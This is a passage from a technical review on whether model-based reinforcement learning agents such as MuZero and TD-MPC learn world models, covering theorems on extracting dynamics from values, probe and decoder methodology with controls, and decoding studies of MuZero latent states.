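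Predicting values for more policies or discount factors cannot always replace predicting them for more goals. Suppose an action leads at random to one of three absorbing states, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step forever. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an average reward of 1 per step, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two sets of probabilities therefore produce the same values under every policy and discount factor. Letcher and colleagues proved that such ambiguous environments exist for any single reward function when there are at least four states.

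These theorems concern the transition rule contained in a whole value function, evaluated at states the researcher already knows, and don't show how to decode anything from a latent state. But they do imply that if two states have different values under any of the goals, an agent that predicts those values correctly must encode them as different latent states. Adding goals can therefore force the encoder to distinguish more states.

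### What the experiments recovered

Letcher and colleagues first tested P-learning in three increasingly random versions of FourRooms, a grid world with 68 open cells. They trained value-based agents on a set of goals, extracted a transition model, and used it to plan for two goals the agents had not been trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
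| Deterministic moves | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves by 90° | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results depend on their set-ups. In the deterministic version, the researchers subtracted a random number between 0 and 1 from each cell's reward, which makes ties practically impossible. The result therefore confirms the theorem about generic rewards but doesn't show that an ordinary goal reward would be enough. In the windy version, they restricted the extraction method to the current cell and its four neighbours as possible outcomes, which reduced the unknowns from 68 to five per move.

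The teleporting version used plain goal rewards and no such hint. Twenty goals leave a null space of at least 48 dimensions, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Requiring probabilities to be non-negative and sum to one probably helped, since most moves in this version still have only one outcome.

The most surprising result came from Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned to bring the fingertip to one of four points and were rewarded only when it was within 0.2 of the target. They estimated action values poorly, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal on three new tasks. One was to reach a particular joint velocity, although no training reward had depended directly on velocity. As with the cart, velocity matters because it determines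 future positions.

The low model error is weaker evidence than it looks. The extracted model adds a learned change to the current state and starts out predicting almost no change, which is nearly right for one short time step. The planning results are better evidence, because a model that predicted no movement would be useless for reaching a new target.

Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns had more accurate extracted models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98). But the sweep varied only the depth and width of the networks, so larger capacity may have improved both return and accuracy.

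In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, one agent trained on four positions and another on four velocities. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can learn similar models. It also means the two models share nearly the same error, which could come from the extraction method.

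### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a similar conclusion using only an agent's policy. To find the probability that an action leads to a certain state, they offer the agent a choice between two goals: make that transition happen at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, or more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more achievable goal, and the $k$ at which it switches reveals the probability $P$. If the agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

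$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=201$, this is about 0.05. The horizon is essential because, as Richens and colleagues also proved, an agent can be optimal at every goal that is decided by its next action while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

Their theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Neither theorem applies to an ordinary MuZero agent, which pursues one objective and can't be given goals like these. Both theorems also concern the model contained in the agent's policy as a whole, so they don't establish what any one latent state contains.

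### How far MuZero and TD-MPC meet the conditions

MuZero and most TD-MPC agents learn from one reward. For the linear cart, predicting one cost was enough to force the agent to represent the full state. In Go, two very different positions can both be certain wins and so have the same value, although MuZero's policy predictions and its predictions several moves ahead distinguish many such positions. The TD-MPC2 agents that learned 80 tasks at once are closer to the many-goal setting, but the tasks are divided among several robots, so each robot has only some of the rewards.

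Real agents also have approximate values. In a deterministic finite environment, P-learning is guaranteed to find the right next state only if the error in the action values, summed over goals, stays below

$$\frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two columns of $M$ and $m$ is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount of 0.99, the error must be less than about a tenth of that distance. Near-ties are therefore almost as bad as ties. In Reacher the method worked despite large value errors, so this worst-case bound can be too pessimistic.

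*λ-models* (2023) shows that the loss MuZero uses to learn values is biased in stochastic environments, even when the model is correct, though it is sound in deterministic ones. When the agent trains its model and values together, as MuZero does, neither converges to the correct solution. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections for this family of losses and find that calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage over deterministic ones.

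Approximation should most affect variables with a weak effect on reward, since an agent can represent them poorly and lose little accuracy in predicting values. This fits the finding in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* that velocities are harder to decode than positions in three families of models, including TD-MPC2. But a weak effect on reward can't be the whole explanation, because one of those families learns without any reward.

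The linear proof doesn't cover neural encoders, which could merge different states that have the same cost. For example, the carts at $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ both have a two-step cost of 2.21, because squaring removes the sign. A linear encoder that keeps both variables has to give them different latent states. Predicting costs after different actions prevents a nonlinear encoder from merging them, because a push to the right takes the first cart further from the origin and brings the second one closer. MuZero and TD-MPC both train on predictions of this kind. Even so, a nonlinear encoder may distort the state in ways that a linear probe can't undo, and Tian and colleagues leave nonlinear systems as an open question.

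The last condition concerns the data. Tian and colleagues use random actions, which push the system in every direction, and Letcher and colleagues extract their continuous models from states spread widely over position and velocity. MuZero and TD-MPC learn mostly from their own increasingly skilled behaviour. Suppose a skilled controller always keeps the cart's velocity at −2 times its position. The two-step cost in its data is then

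$$1.81p^2+0.18\,p(-2p)+0.01\,(-2p)^2=1.49\,p^2,$$

so an encoder that stores only position can predict it perfectly. A probe tested on the same data would still report the correct velocity, simply by multiplying the position by −2. It would fail as soon as something pushed the cart out of that pattern.

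## What a decoder fitted after training can and cannot show

A pixel decoder can draw details that the latent state does not contain, just as a probe can compute velocity from position. It can also miss information that the latent state contains. What a reconstruction shows about an agent therefore depends on how the researcher fitted the decoder and what they compared it with.

### The procedure

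A post-hoc decoder learns to reconstruct observations from an agent's latent states after the agent's own training has ended. Fitting a probe works the same way, with a variable from the simulator in place of the observation:

1. Freeze the agent's weights, so that nothing in the later steps can change its latent states.
2. Run episodes, and save each latent state together with the observation or the simulator variables from the same moment.
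3. Set some whole episodes aside for testing.
4. Fit the decoder or probe on the remaining episodes.
5. Measure its error on the test episodes.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* used 1,000 episodes of 100 steps in each environment, with random actions that covered a wide range of positions and speeds. Probes were fitted on 80% of the episodes and tested on the rest. Each variable had one probe, except that each angle had two, one for its cosine and one for its sine, because a single probe for the angle would have a large error if it predicted 359° when the true angle was 1°.

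Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a random 80% of frames went into the fitting set, about 96% of the test frames would have a direct neighbour in it, and a decoder could score well by reproducing that neighbour. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) fitted a pixel decoder for PushT, a task in which a pusher slides a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. With a split by frame, the decoder's squared error was 7.1 times lower than that of always guessing the average image, but on new frames it was only 3.7 times lower.

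Their latent states came from the model that *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced. This model learns from images and actions by predicting its own next latent state, without rewards or a reconstruction loss. Much of the recent work on decoding uses it or its variants.

### What squared error makes a decoder draw

A typical pixel decoder is small. The one in *H-JEPA* (2026) has a learned query for each of 256 image patches. Each query attends to the latent state $z$ through four attention blocks, and a linear layer maps the result to the pixels of that patch. Training minimises the squared error between the observation $o$ and its reconstruction $D(z)$.

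The purple walls that a decoder paints when red and blue corridors share a latent state follow from a general property of this loss. Let $m(z)=\mathbb E[o\mid z]$ be the average of all the observations in the data that the encoder maps to $z$. Then

$$\mathbb E\|o-D(z)\|^2=\mathbb E\|o-m(z)\|^2+\mathbb E\|m(z)-D(z)\|^2.$$

The cross term drops out because $o-m(z)$ averages to zero for every latent state. No decoder can reduce $\mathbb E\|o-m(z)\|^2$, which measures how much observations with the same latent state differ. The rest of the error comes from the decoder and is zero only if the decoder outputs the average $m(z)$ exactly. A test error gives the sum of the two, so it alone cannot show whether the latent state lacks a detail or the decoder failed to recover it.

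*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) applied this result to AlexNet, an image classifier, and to older hand-designed image features. It used the amount of blur to measure how many different images map to the same features.

Another way to invert features is to search for an image that produces them. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) explains that different random starts give different images, which can all be equally good answers. Images from an earlier search method looked sharper than Dosovitskiy and Brox's blurry averages, but those made from AlexNet's higher layers lost the colours and positions of objects, which the averages kept.

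Squared error also gives small objects very little weight. Suppose a white ball covers 4 of the 9,216 pixels in a black 96 × 96 frame, and the latent state narrows its position to ten equally likely places that don't overlap. If black is 0 and white is 1, the best reconstruction has a ball of brightness 0.1 in each place. Its squared error is $4\times(0.9^2+9\times0.1^2)=3.6$, compared with 4 for leaving the ball out. Learning this reconstruction therefore barely lowers the loss, and a viewer would probably see an empty frame even though the latent state has narrowed the ball's position from more than 2,000 possible places to ten.

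Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, found a similar weakness in encoders trained with pixel losses. They fitted linear probes to frozen encoders for 22 Atari games and scored them by F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. For the positions of small objects, such as balls and missiles, an encoder trained to predict the next frame scored 0.31. Their own encoder, trained to match patches of consecutive frames, scored 0.51. They suggest that pixel losses barely penalise a model for missing a small object because it covers so few pixels.

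### Pixels or variables, linear or nonlinear

A pixel decoder needs no labels and can reveal details that nobody thought to test for. A probe covers only the variables the researcher chose and needs their true values, which usually come from a simulator. But it gives an error for each variable in units such as degrees or metres, even when the object occupies only a few pixels.

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy by $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the variance of the target. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and predictions worse than guessing the mean score below 0.

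*LeWorldModel* uses linear probes to test whether information is linearly accessible, and nonlinear probes to test whether it is present in a more complex form. Suppose a latent state for the maze stores two numbers, each 1 or −1. The first shows whether the goal is on the left or the right. The second is 1 if the walls are red and the goal is on the right, or if the walls are blue and the goal is on the left, and −1 otherwise. If all four combinations of wall colour and goal side are equally common, neither number correlates with wall colour, so a linear probe can do no better than chance. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers and get the colour right every time.

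*Understanding the limits of latent world models* scrambles the true state of a cart and pole with a fixed, invertible nonlinear function, which removes no information. A nonlinear probe recovers the state with an $R^2$ of 1, but a linear probe does poorly.

The choice of probe can also change which of two models looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a faster variant with the original on PushT. A linear probe recovered the block's angle more accurately from the original's latent states, but a nonlinear probe recovered it more accurately from the variant's.

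If a linear probe can recover a variable from the latent state, a single layer of the agent's own networks could too. If the probe fails, the agent may still be able to recover the variable, because its dynamics and prediction networks are nonlinear.

### From a good reconstruction to a claim about the agent

To get from "the decoder succeeds" to "the agent represents this", a researcher needs five premises:

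1. The decoder is accurate on episodes outside the fitting set.
2. It needs the latent state for this, and could not do as well from general knowledge of what observations look like.
3. The latent state contains the variable itself, and not just something that accompanies it in the data.
4. The variable is there because of the agent's training.
5. The agent's own networks use it to predict or plan.

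Testing a decoder on new episodes measures its accuracy, and comparing it with simple guesses shows whether the latent state contributes to that accuracy. Good results on both support only the conclusion that the latent state contains information about the variable that this decoder can extract.

Showing that the latent state contains the variable itself is harder, because a decoder can learn to infer the variable from the rest of the scene. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed some of their features from greyscale images and trained the decoder to output colour. It often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly because it had learned their usual colours, but it left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. The remedy is to test the decoder on scenes that break the usual patterns.

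Accurate decoding does not show that the agent uses the decoded information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research, calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained after the model, so its accuracy shows only that the latent states correlate with a variable, which may have no effect on the model's predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment that trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, making it useless for their task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' internal states. Similarly, MuZero's encoder might include wall colour in the latent state while the prediction and dynamics networks ignore it. To test whether they use it, a researcher has to change the colour in the latent state and see whether the agent's predictions change.

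### Why a decoder can fail

A decoder can fail because the latent states lack the information or because it was fitted on too little data, and the failure alone doesn't show which. *PhyLatent* (2026) fitted linear probes to LeWorldModel's frozen latent states in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. $R^2$ was 0.744 with all the fitting data and 0.268 with 1% of it (at most 84 samples), although the latent states were identical. The shortage of data also exaggerated the gap between LeWorldModel and the paper's own model, which grew from 0.13 with all the data to 0.34 with 1% of it.

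A decoder fitted to encoded states can also fail on unrolled ones, though in *Mind the Gap* (2026) the images decoded from predicted latent states were only moderately worse than those from encoded ones. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) decodes imagined frames of a robot task that included irrelevant blocks. The blocks were either missing or misplaced, and the researchers believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced ones.

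Bansal and colleagues separate the decoder's errors from the model's by placing three images side by side: the real frame, the decoded encoding of that frame, and the decoded prediction for the same moment. Any difference between the real frame and its decoded encoding comes from the decoder. They attribute differences between the decoded encoding and the decoded prediction to the model.

This last step isn't quite safe, because the decoder could fail on an unfamiliar unrolled state even if that state contained the right information. Comparing the latent states directly helps, because it doesn't involve the decoder. In a navigation task with two rooms, the decoded prediction showed the agent stuck at a wall while the real agent went through the doorway. The distance between the predicted latent state and the true encoding had also risen from 0.101 to 1.85, so the model itself had probably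 gone wrong, although padding in the later steps makes these two figures only roughly comparable.

A researcher can also fit a second decoder to unrolled states, paired with the observations that followed. If it succeeds where the original decoder failed, the dynamics network had kept the information but stored it differently. A single decoder for both kinds of state may need more capacity. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) describes decoders that train together with the model. Giving unrolled states a separate decoder raised a score for long-range prediction from 0.43 to 0.90 when the decoder was linear and the latent state had 128 numbers. A shared decoder worked better when the decoder was stronger and the latent state smaller.

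### Controls

| Control | How it works | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | Always output the average observation | A low error that only reflects how alike the observations are |
| Shuffled targets | Fit a probe after mixing up the targets | A score that needs no real link between latent state and target |
| Untrained encoder | Fit the same decoder to a network with random weights | Success that owes nothing to the agent's training |
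| Nearest neighbour | Output the observation stored with the closest latent state in the fitting set | A decoder that merely recalls old frames |
| Limited capacity | Use a linear probe or a very small network | A mapping that the probe has memorised |

Bansal and colleagues' decoder for the two-room task had an error 324 times lower than that of the dataset's mean image, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.997. Their PushT decoder's error was 3.7 times lower, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.73. They trust the PushT decoder to locate the block and the pusher, but don't treat its blur as evidence about the model.

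One use of shuffling is to measure how well a probe does without information from the latent state. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, the control probe learns from shuffled targets and then predicts the real ones, so it can do little better than guess a typical value.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure memorisation instead. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal states of a language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

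| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was almost no better than the linear one at the real task, but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

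Memorisation helps in that experiment because the same words occur in both the fitting and the test data. In continuous control, an agent's latent states seldom repeat exactly, so testing on new episodes already reveals much of the memorisation. Memorisation is a greater risk in board games and Atari, where every episode may start the same way. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design control tasks for properties of units larger than words.

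*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the shuffled-label control by shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes still beat the control, so position alone does not explain their accuracy. The equivalent for an agent would be to shuffle labels among frames from the same time step. This would control for elapsed time in tasks such as Cartpole Swingup, where the pole starts low and ends high, so a probe could predict its angle fairly well just from how far the episode has run.

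*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against both control tasks and small probes. It objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. According to Belinkov, the paper favours the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise, which is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the internal states. A probe that needs a complicated rule then scores worse than an equally accurate one with a simple rule. For MuZero and TD-MPC, a strong decoder is better for testing what the encoder has discarded, and a small probe for testing what the agent could easily read.

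The comparison with an untrained encoder is especially important for game screens. Across Anand and colleagues' 22 games, linear probes on a convolutional network with random weights had a mean F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.14 for always guessing the most common value. An encoder trained to compress and reconstruct frames scored 0.40, and in the game Freeway it scored 0.01 while the random network scored 0.50. Decoding a variable from a trained agent is therefore little evidence about the effect of its training unless the score is higher than the untrained network's. If the score is lower, training must have removed the variable or made it harder to decode.

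A perfect score is rarely possible, so an upper bound is also useful. When Anand and colleagues trained the encoder directly on the labels, the mean F1 was 0.82. Their best encoder trained without labels scored 0.68, which is much closer to that bound than to 1.

The nearest-neighbour control is easy to run because it requires no training. If a decoder's output is no closer to the true observation than a stored frame is, the decoder may have memorised its sharp images from the fitting set. In that case, a fairer test holds out whole regions of the environment, such as levels or board openings, as well as episodes.

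### Equal probe scores, unequal success

A model can pass all these controls and still plan badly. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of LeWorldModel on PushT for one epoch each. Three had extra training losses, such as one for predicting which action led from one latent state to the next. Linear probes on the frozen latent states then predicted the physical state, the action between two latent states, and the action a demonstrator took towards a goal.

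| Version | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Goal-action $R^2$ | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra losses | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Action prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| All extra losses | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
| Action and goal-action prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |

Across four versions, no probe score varied by more than 0.03, while success ranged over 43 percentage points. The probes did detect the failure of a fifth version, whose latent states had collapsed. It had a state $R^2$ of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time.

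Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the latent space. The planner picks the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the encoding of a goal image. Suppose a latent state stores the block's position multiplied by 10 and its angle multiplied by 0.1. A linear probe can recover both variables perfectly. But a one-unit error in position adds 100 to the squared distance, while a one-unit error in angle adds only 0.01, so the angle has almost no effect on which actions the planner picks.

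To test this, they ranked random plans by latent distance and by true distance to the goal. The rank correlation was 0.28 without extra losses and 0.41 to 0.42 with them. How closely latent distance matches true distance can't fully explain the difference in success rates, because the versions with 64.0% and 92.7% success had almost the same correlation.

The result applies only partly to MuZero and TD-MPC. Neither plans by distance to a goal image, and their reward and value networks can give more weight to a variable no matter how small its scale is in the latent state. None of the four versions learned from the environment's real rewards or values. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once, and the gap was largest early in training. The best version succeeded 98.7% of the time after ten epochs, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel.

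A decoder tests only part of what planning needs, and this also applies to MuZero and TD-MPC. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, a cart-pole planner used the true state as its latent state, but its predicted transitions were noisy. As the noise increased, decoding stayed perfect but the reward fell.

### Decoders that train with the agent

A jointly trained decoder adds its reconstruction loss to the agent's own:

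$$\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)=\mathcal L_{\text{agent}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\left\|o-D_\phi(h_\theta(o))\right\|^2$$

Fitting a decoder after training changes only the decoder's weights and leaves the agent's weights fixed. With joint training, the gradient of the reconstruction error passes through the decoder into the encoder and changes the latent states. In the maze, encoding wall colour lowers the reconstruction loss, so joint training pushes the colour into the latent state. Finding it there therefore doesn't show whether value prediction would have kept it.

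Dosovitskiy and Brox first fitted decoders to a frozen AlexNet, then let reconstruction training change AlexNet's weights as well. Reconstruction error from the higher layers fell sharply, and images reconstructed from the last convolutional layer became almost perfect. They used the gap between the two results to estimate how much image information AlexNet had lost by training only to classify.

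Joint training can change the agent's behaviour too. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a robot's policy improved more when its world model was trained with a decoder than without one. The paper suggests that reconstruction preserves extra information that helps policy learning. It also cites LeWorldModel, which planned better without a decoder.

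The main difference between the two methods is whether the decoder's gradient reaches the encoder. The timing of the decoder's training matters less. *LeWorldModel* shows images decoded at successive stages of training. The images became more accurate even though no reconstruction loss influenced the model, so learning to predict latent states must have made the scene easier to recover.

Researchers have fitted both kinds of decoder to MuZero. A decoder trained jointly with the agent can show that a latent state can hold the whole observation while the agent still plays well. Only a decoder whose gradient never reaches the agent can show what the latent state keeps of the observation when the agent is trained only on rewards, values and policies.

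## What decoders recover from MuZero when its weights are frozen

Most of the evidence about MuZero agents that learned only from rewards, values and policies comes from three studies published in 2021. One plots the latent states of a small agent directly, and the other two decode game screens. In all three, the encoded states preserved the current observation well, but the unrolled states were much harder to read. It is still unclear how much of this difference comes from lost information and how much from a change in how the agent stores it.

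### MountainCar in four numbers

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent observes the car's position and velocity, which make up the full state. In the smallest agents, the latent state has only four numbers, so a plot can show nearly all of it.

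The agent rescales each four-number latent state so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. For example, the raw output (0.2, 1.4, 0.8, 0.5) becomes (0, 1, 0.5, 0.25). Only two entries can then vary freely, which matches the number of variables in MountainCar.

De Vries and colleagues encoded a grid of positions and velocities, then reduced the latent states from four dimensions to three with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. They drew stripes on the original grid and looked at where the stripes ended up, without fitting a decoder. The grid had become a curved sheet, stretched in some places and squeezed in others, but largely recognisable.

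The theory predicts that the grid would survive, because position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal. The evidence is visual, though, and De Vries and colleagues do not report how accurately a probe could recover position or velocity from the latent state.

All the latent states lay close together at the start of training and spread out as the agent learned. This spreading doesn't show that training created the grid, because an untrained encoder could contain the same grid at a smaller scale, and a decoder could enlarge it.

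The sheet is also warped so that states of very high and very low value, which often lie side by side on the original grid, are far apart in the latent space. Neighboring states can differ this much in value because a car with slightly more speed may clear the hill on this swing, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero groups states that are "dynamically close", meaning that the car can get from one to the other in a few steps.

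The plot is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that a network trained to predict value puts states with different values in different places. Results from MountainCar can't be used to tell the two explanations apart because, as de Vries and colleagues point out, it has one starting region and one goal, so states a few steps apart also have similar values.

### Encoded and unrolled paths

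De Vries and colleagues traced a single successful drive through the latent space twice. First, they encoded every observation along the way. Then they encoded only the first observation and applied the dynamics network once for each action the agent had taken. Their most important finding was that this second, unrolled path ran through a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly, in different experiments and training runs.

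MuZero's loss doesn't prevent this, because the prediction network can learn to give the right outputs in two regions. De Vries and colleagues suspect that this wastes data, because what the agent learns about a situation in one region may not carry over to the other. Some of the distance may also be accumulated error, because the MountainCar agents trained on three-step unrolls and a successful drive takes many more steps.

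To bring the paths together, de Vries and colleagues tested two extra losses. In the notation used so far, with $D$ for a decoder, they are

$$\ell^{c}=\sum_{k\ge1}\left\|h(o_{t+k})-z^{k}\right\|^2,\qquad \ell^{d}=\sum_{k\ge1}\left\|o_{t+k}-D(z^{k})\right\|^2.$$

The first is a consistency loss, although the paper calls it contrastive. It blocks gradients through the later encodings, so the unrolled states move towards the encoded ones and not the reverse. The second adds a jointly trained decoder, which reconstructs each later observation from the unrolled state.

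Both losses drew the two paths closer, and the consistency loss kept them almost together. The decoder loss probably had a weaker effect because it requires an unrolled state to contain the next observation only in some form that $D$ can learn to decode, which need not match what the encoder would have produced.

The extra losses' effect on performance depended on the task. In CartPole, which gives a reward at every step, plain MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs, and neither loss improved on this. At a medium weight of 0.1, both seemed to hurt performance. In MountainCar, where rewards are sparse, both agents with an extra loss learned faster than plain MuZero, and the one with the consistency loss learned fastest. All three agents eventually performed equally well. De Vries and colleagues think the extra losses help most when rewards are too rare to shape the latent space early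 in training.

They also tested the trained MountainCar agents with real observations only at fixed intervals. Between observations, the agents had to rely on their dynamics networks. All of them still solved the task with one observation every ten steps. Most got worse with longer gaps, but an agent with the consistency loss and a four-number latent state kept succeeding with gaps of up to 200 steps. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so at the longest gap this agent solved the task using only the first observation. The result comes from a single run of each version, so it may not be typical.

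The ten-step result shows that an unrolled state can be far from the encoding of the true observation and still be useful. Plain MuZero's unrolled states had left the region where its encoded states lie, but they still contained enough information to drive the car. That may not be much information, because an agent can get the car out of the valley in MountainCar by always pushing in the direction it is already moving, which requires little more than the sign of the velocity.

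### Atari frames from EfficientZero

MountainCar's observations are only two numbers, but Ye and colleagues looked at the same gap in Atari, where observations are images. They used decoded images to find out why EfficientZero did so much worse without its consistency loss. Removing this loss cut the agent's mean score across 26 games from 194% of human performance to 88%, and its median from 109% to 34%. Removing either of EfficientZero's other two changes to MuZero lowered both scores less.

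Ye and colleagues froze one network trained with the consistency loss and one trained without it. The decoder had the encoder's architecture in reverse. EfficientZero's encoder compresses four colour frames 48-fold, from 110,592 numbers to 2,304 (64 feature maps of 6 × 6). They then applied the decoder to the encoding of the current observation and to the unrolled states for the next five steps.

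| Latent state | Trained without consistency loss | Trained with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, current frame | Good reconstruction | Good reconstruction |
| Unrolled, one to five steps ahead | No recognisable reconstruction | Basic features of the frame |

The reconstructions of current frames show that the latent state retains information beyond rewards, values and policies, even when the loss is based on those quantities. Ye and colleagues did not decode an untrained encoder for comparison, so training may not be the reason the latent state retains this information.

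The decoder's failure on unrolled states is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues describe the decoder as recovering an observation $o_t$ from the encoder's output for that observation, and they don't mention fitting it to unrolled states. If it was trained only on encoded states, its failure shows that the dynamics network's outputs differ from the encoder's, but not that the dynamics network lost the visual information.

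For example, suppose a latent state has two entries, and the encoder writes a ball's position $x$ as $(x,0)$ while the dynamics network writes it as $(0,x)$. The agent's prediction network is trained on both kinds of state, so it can recover the position from either by adding the two entries. A decoder fitted only to encoded states is trained on data where the second entry is always 0, so it may ignore that entry and place the ball at position 0 in every unrolled state. It would produce the same picture if the dynamics network had kept no information about the ball and returned $(0,0)$.

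Ye and colleagues cautiously describe the result as "distributional shifts" between the two sets of latent states. This wording fits the experiment, since the unrecognisable images do not prove that the agent plans with meaningless states.

The experiment also can't show that the consistency loss raised the scores by making unrolled states decodable, because the loss also changes the encoder and gives the agent a much richer training signal when data is scarce. Its benefits also vary. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, added the consistency loss to MuZero without EfficientZero's other changes and trained the agents for 100,000 steps. The average score rose in Pong and Breakout but fell in Ms. Pac-Man. A reconstruction loss helped in none of the three games. Results in Pong also rose and fell irregularly as the weight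 of either loss changed.

Popovici's plain MuZero scored 7.4 in Pong, compared with −6.7 for the one Ye and colleagues had trained. This difference, a third of the range of possible scores, came from implementation details. An experiment on one pair of frozen networks may therefore be weak evidence about MuZero in general.

### Missing characters in Procgen

Better evidence of lost information comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game and tested it on new ones. They compared plain MuZero with a version that also learned to reconstruct its observations.

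A pixel decoder was trained alongside plain MuZero to see what the agent represented. The decoder's gradient was blocked from reaching the agent, so it had no influence on the agent's weights and serves the same purpose as a decoder fitted after training.

The decoded frames came from two games, Chaser and Climber, and covered the current step and five steps ahead. Plain MuZero's latent states lacked fine details, including the positions of some characters and enemies. In Chaser, the decoder placed the player's character correctly in the current frame but imprecisely after five imagined steps. The agent trained with reconstruction tracked the character over several steps.

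Value equivalence would allow an agent to forget the background, but the character's position determines which rewards the agent can reach. The position is also not hard to predict in principle, because the character moves as the player directs and the dynamics network receives every action. Anand and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and suggest that, in complex environments with changing levels, rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the task-relevant dynamics.

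A shift between encoded and unrolled states is a less likely explanation here than in EfficientZero. The reconstruction loss applies to an image decoded at every unrolled step, and Anand and colleagues describe the plain agent's decoder as the same addition with the gradient blocked. If that decoder was trained on the same steps, it was trained on unrolled states and still didn't recover the character's position.

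The comparison between the two agents is less secure, because their decoders may have had different losses. Anand and colleagues describe the plain agent's decoder as trained with mean squared error. The loss of the reconstruction agent adds the largest error on any single pixel:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(o_i-\hat o_i)^2+\max_i\,(o_i-\hat o_i)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is one colour value in the frame, $\hat o_i$ is its reconstruction and $n$ is the number of such values. Leaving a white object of four pixels out of a black 96 × 96 frame adds 0.0004 to the first term but 1 to the second, so training with the second term penalises a decoder much more for omitting small characters. This could explain some of the missing details in plain MuZero's images, but it can't easily explain why the same decoder accurately drew the character in Chaser at the current step but not five steps later.

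Anand and colleagues argue that plain MuZero's model is poor in some games and that errors build up as it plans. The scores on unseen levels support this for Climber but not for Chaser. A score of 1 is the highest possible in each game:

| Agent | Chaser | Climber |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MuZero | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| With reconstruction loss | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| With self-predictive loss | 0.89 | 0.83 |

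In Climber, the reconstruction loss improved both the decoded images and the score. In Chaser, it made the character's future position visible in the decoded images but left the median score unchanged. The contrastive and self-predictive losses, which train the agent to predict features of future frames without reconstructing the frames, raised the Chaser score almost fourfold. The decoded images do not cover agents trained with those two losses, so they can't show whether those agents' unrolled states contained the character's position. Runs with the reconstruction loss also varied widely, and the agent in the images may have played better than the median.

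### Separating a shift from lost information

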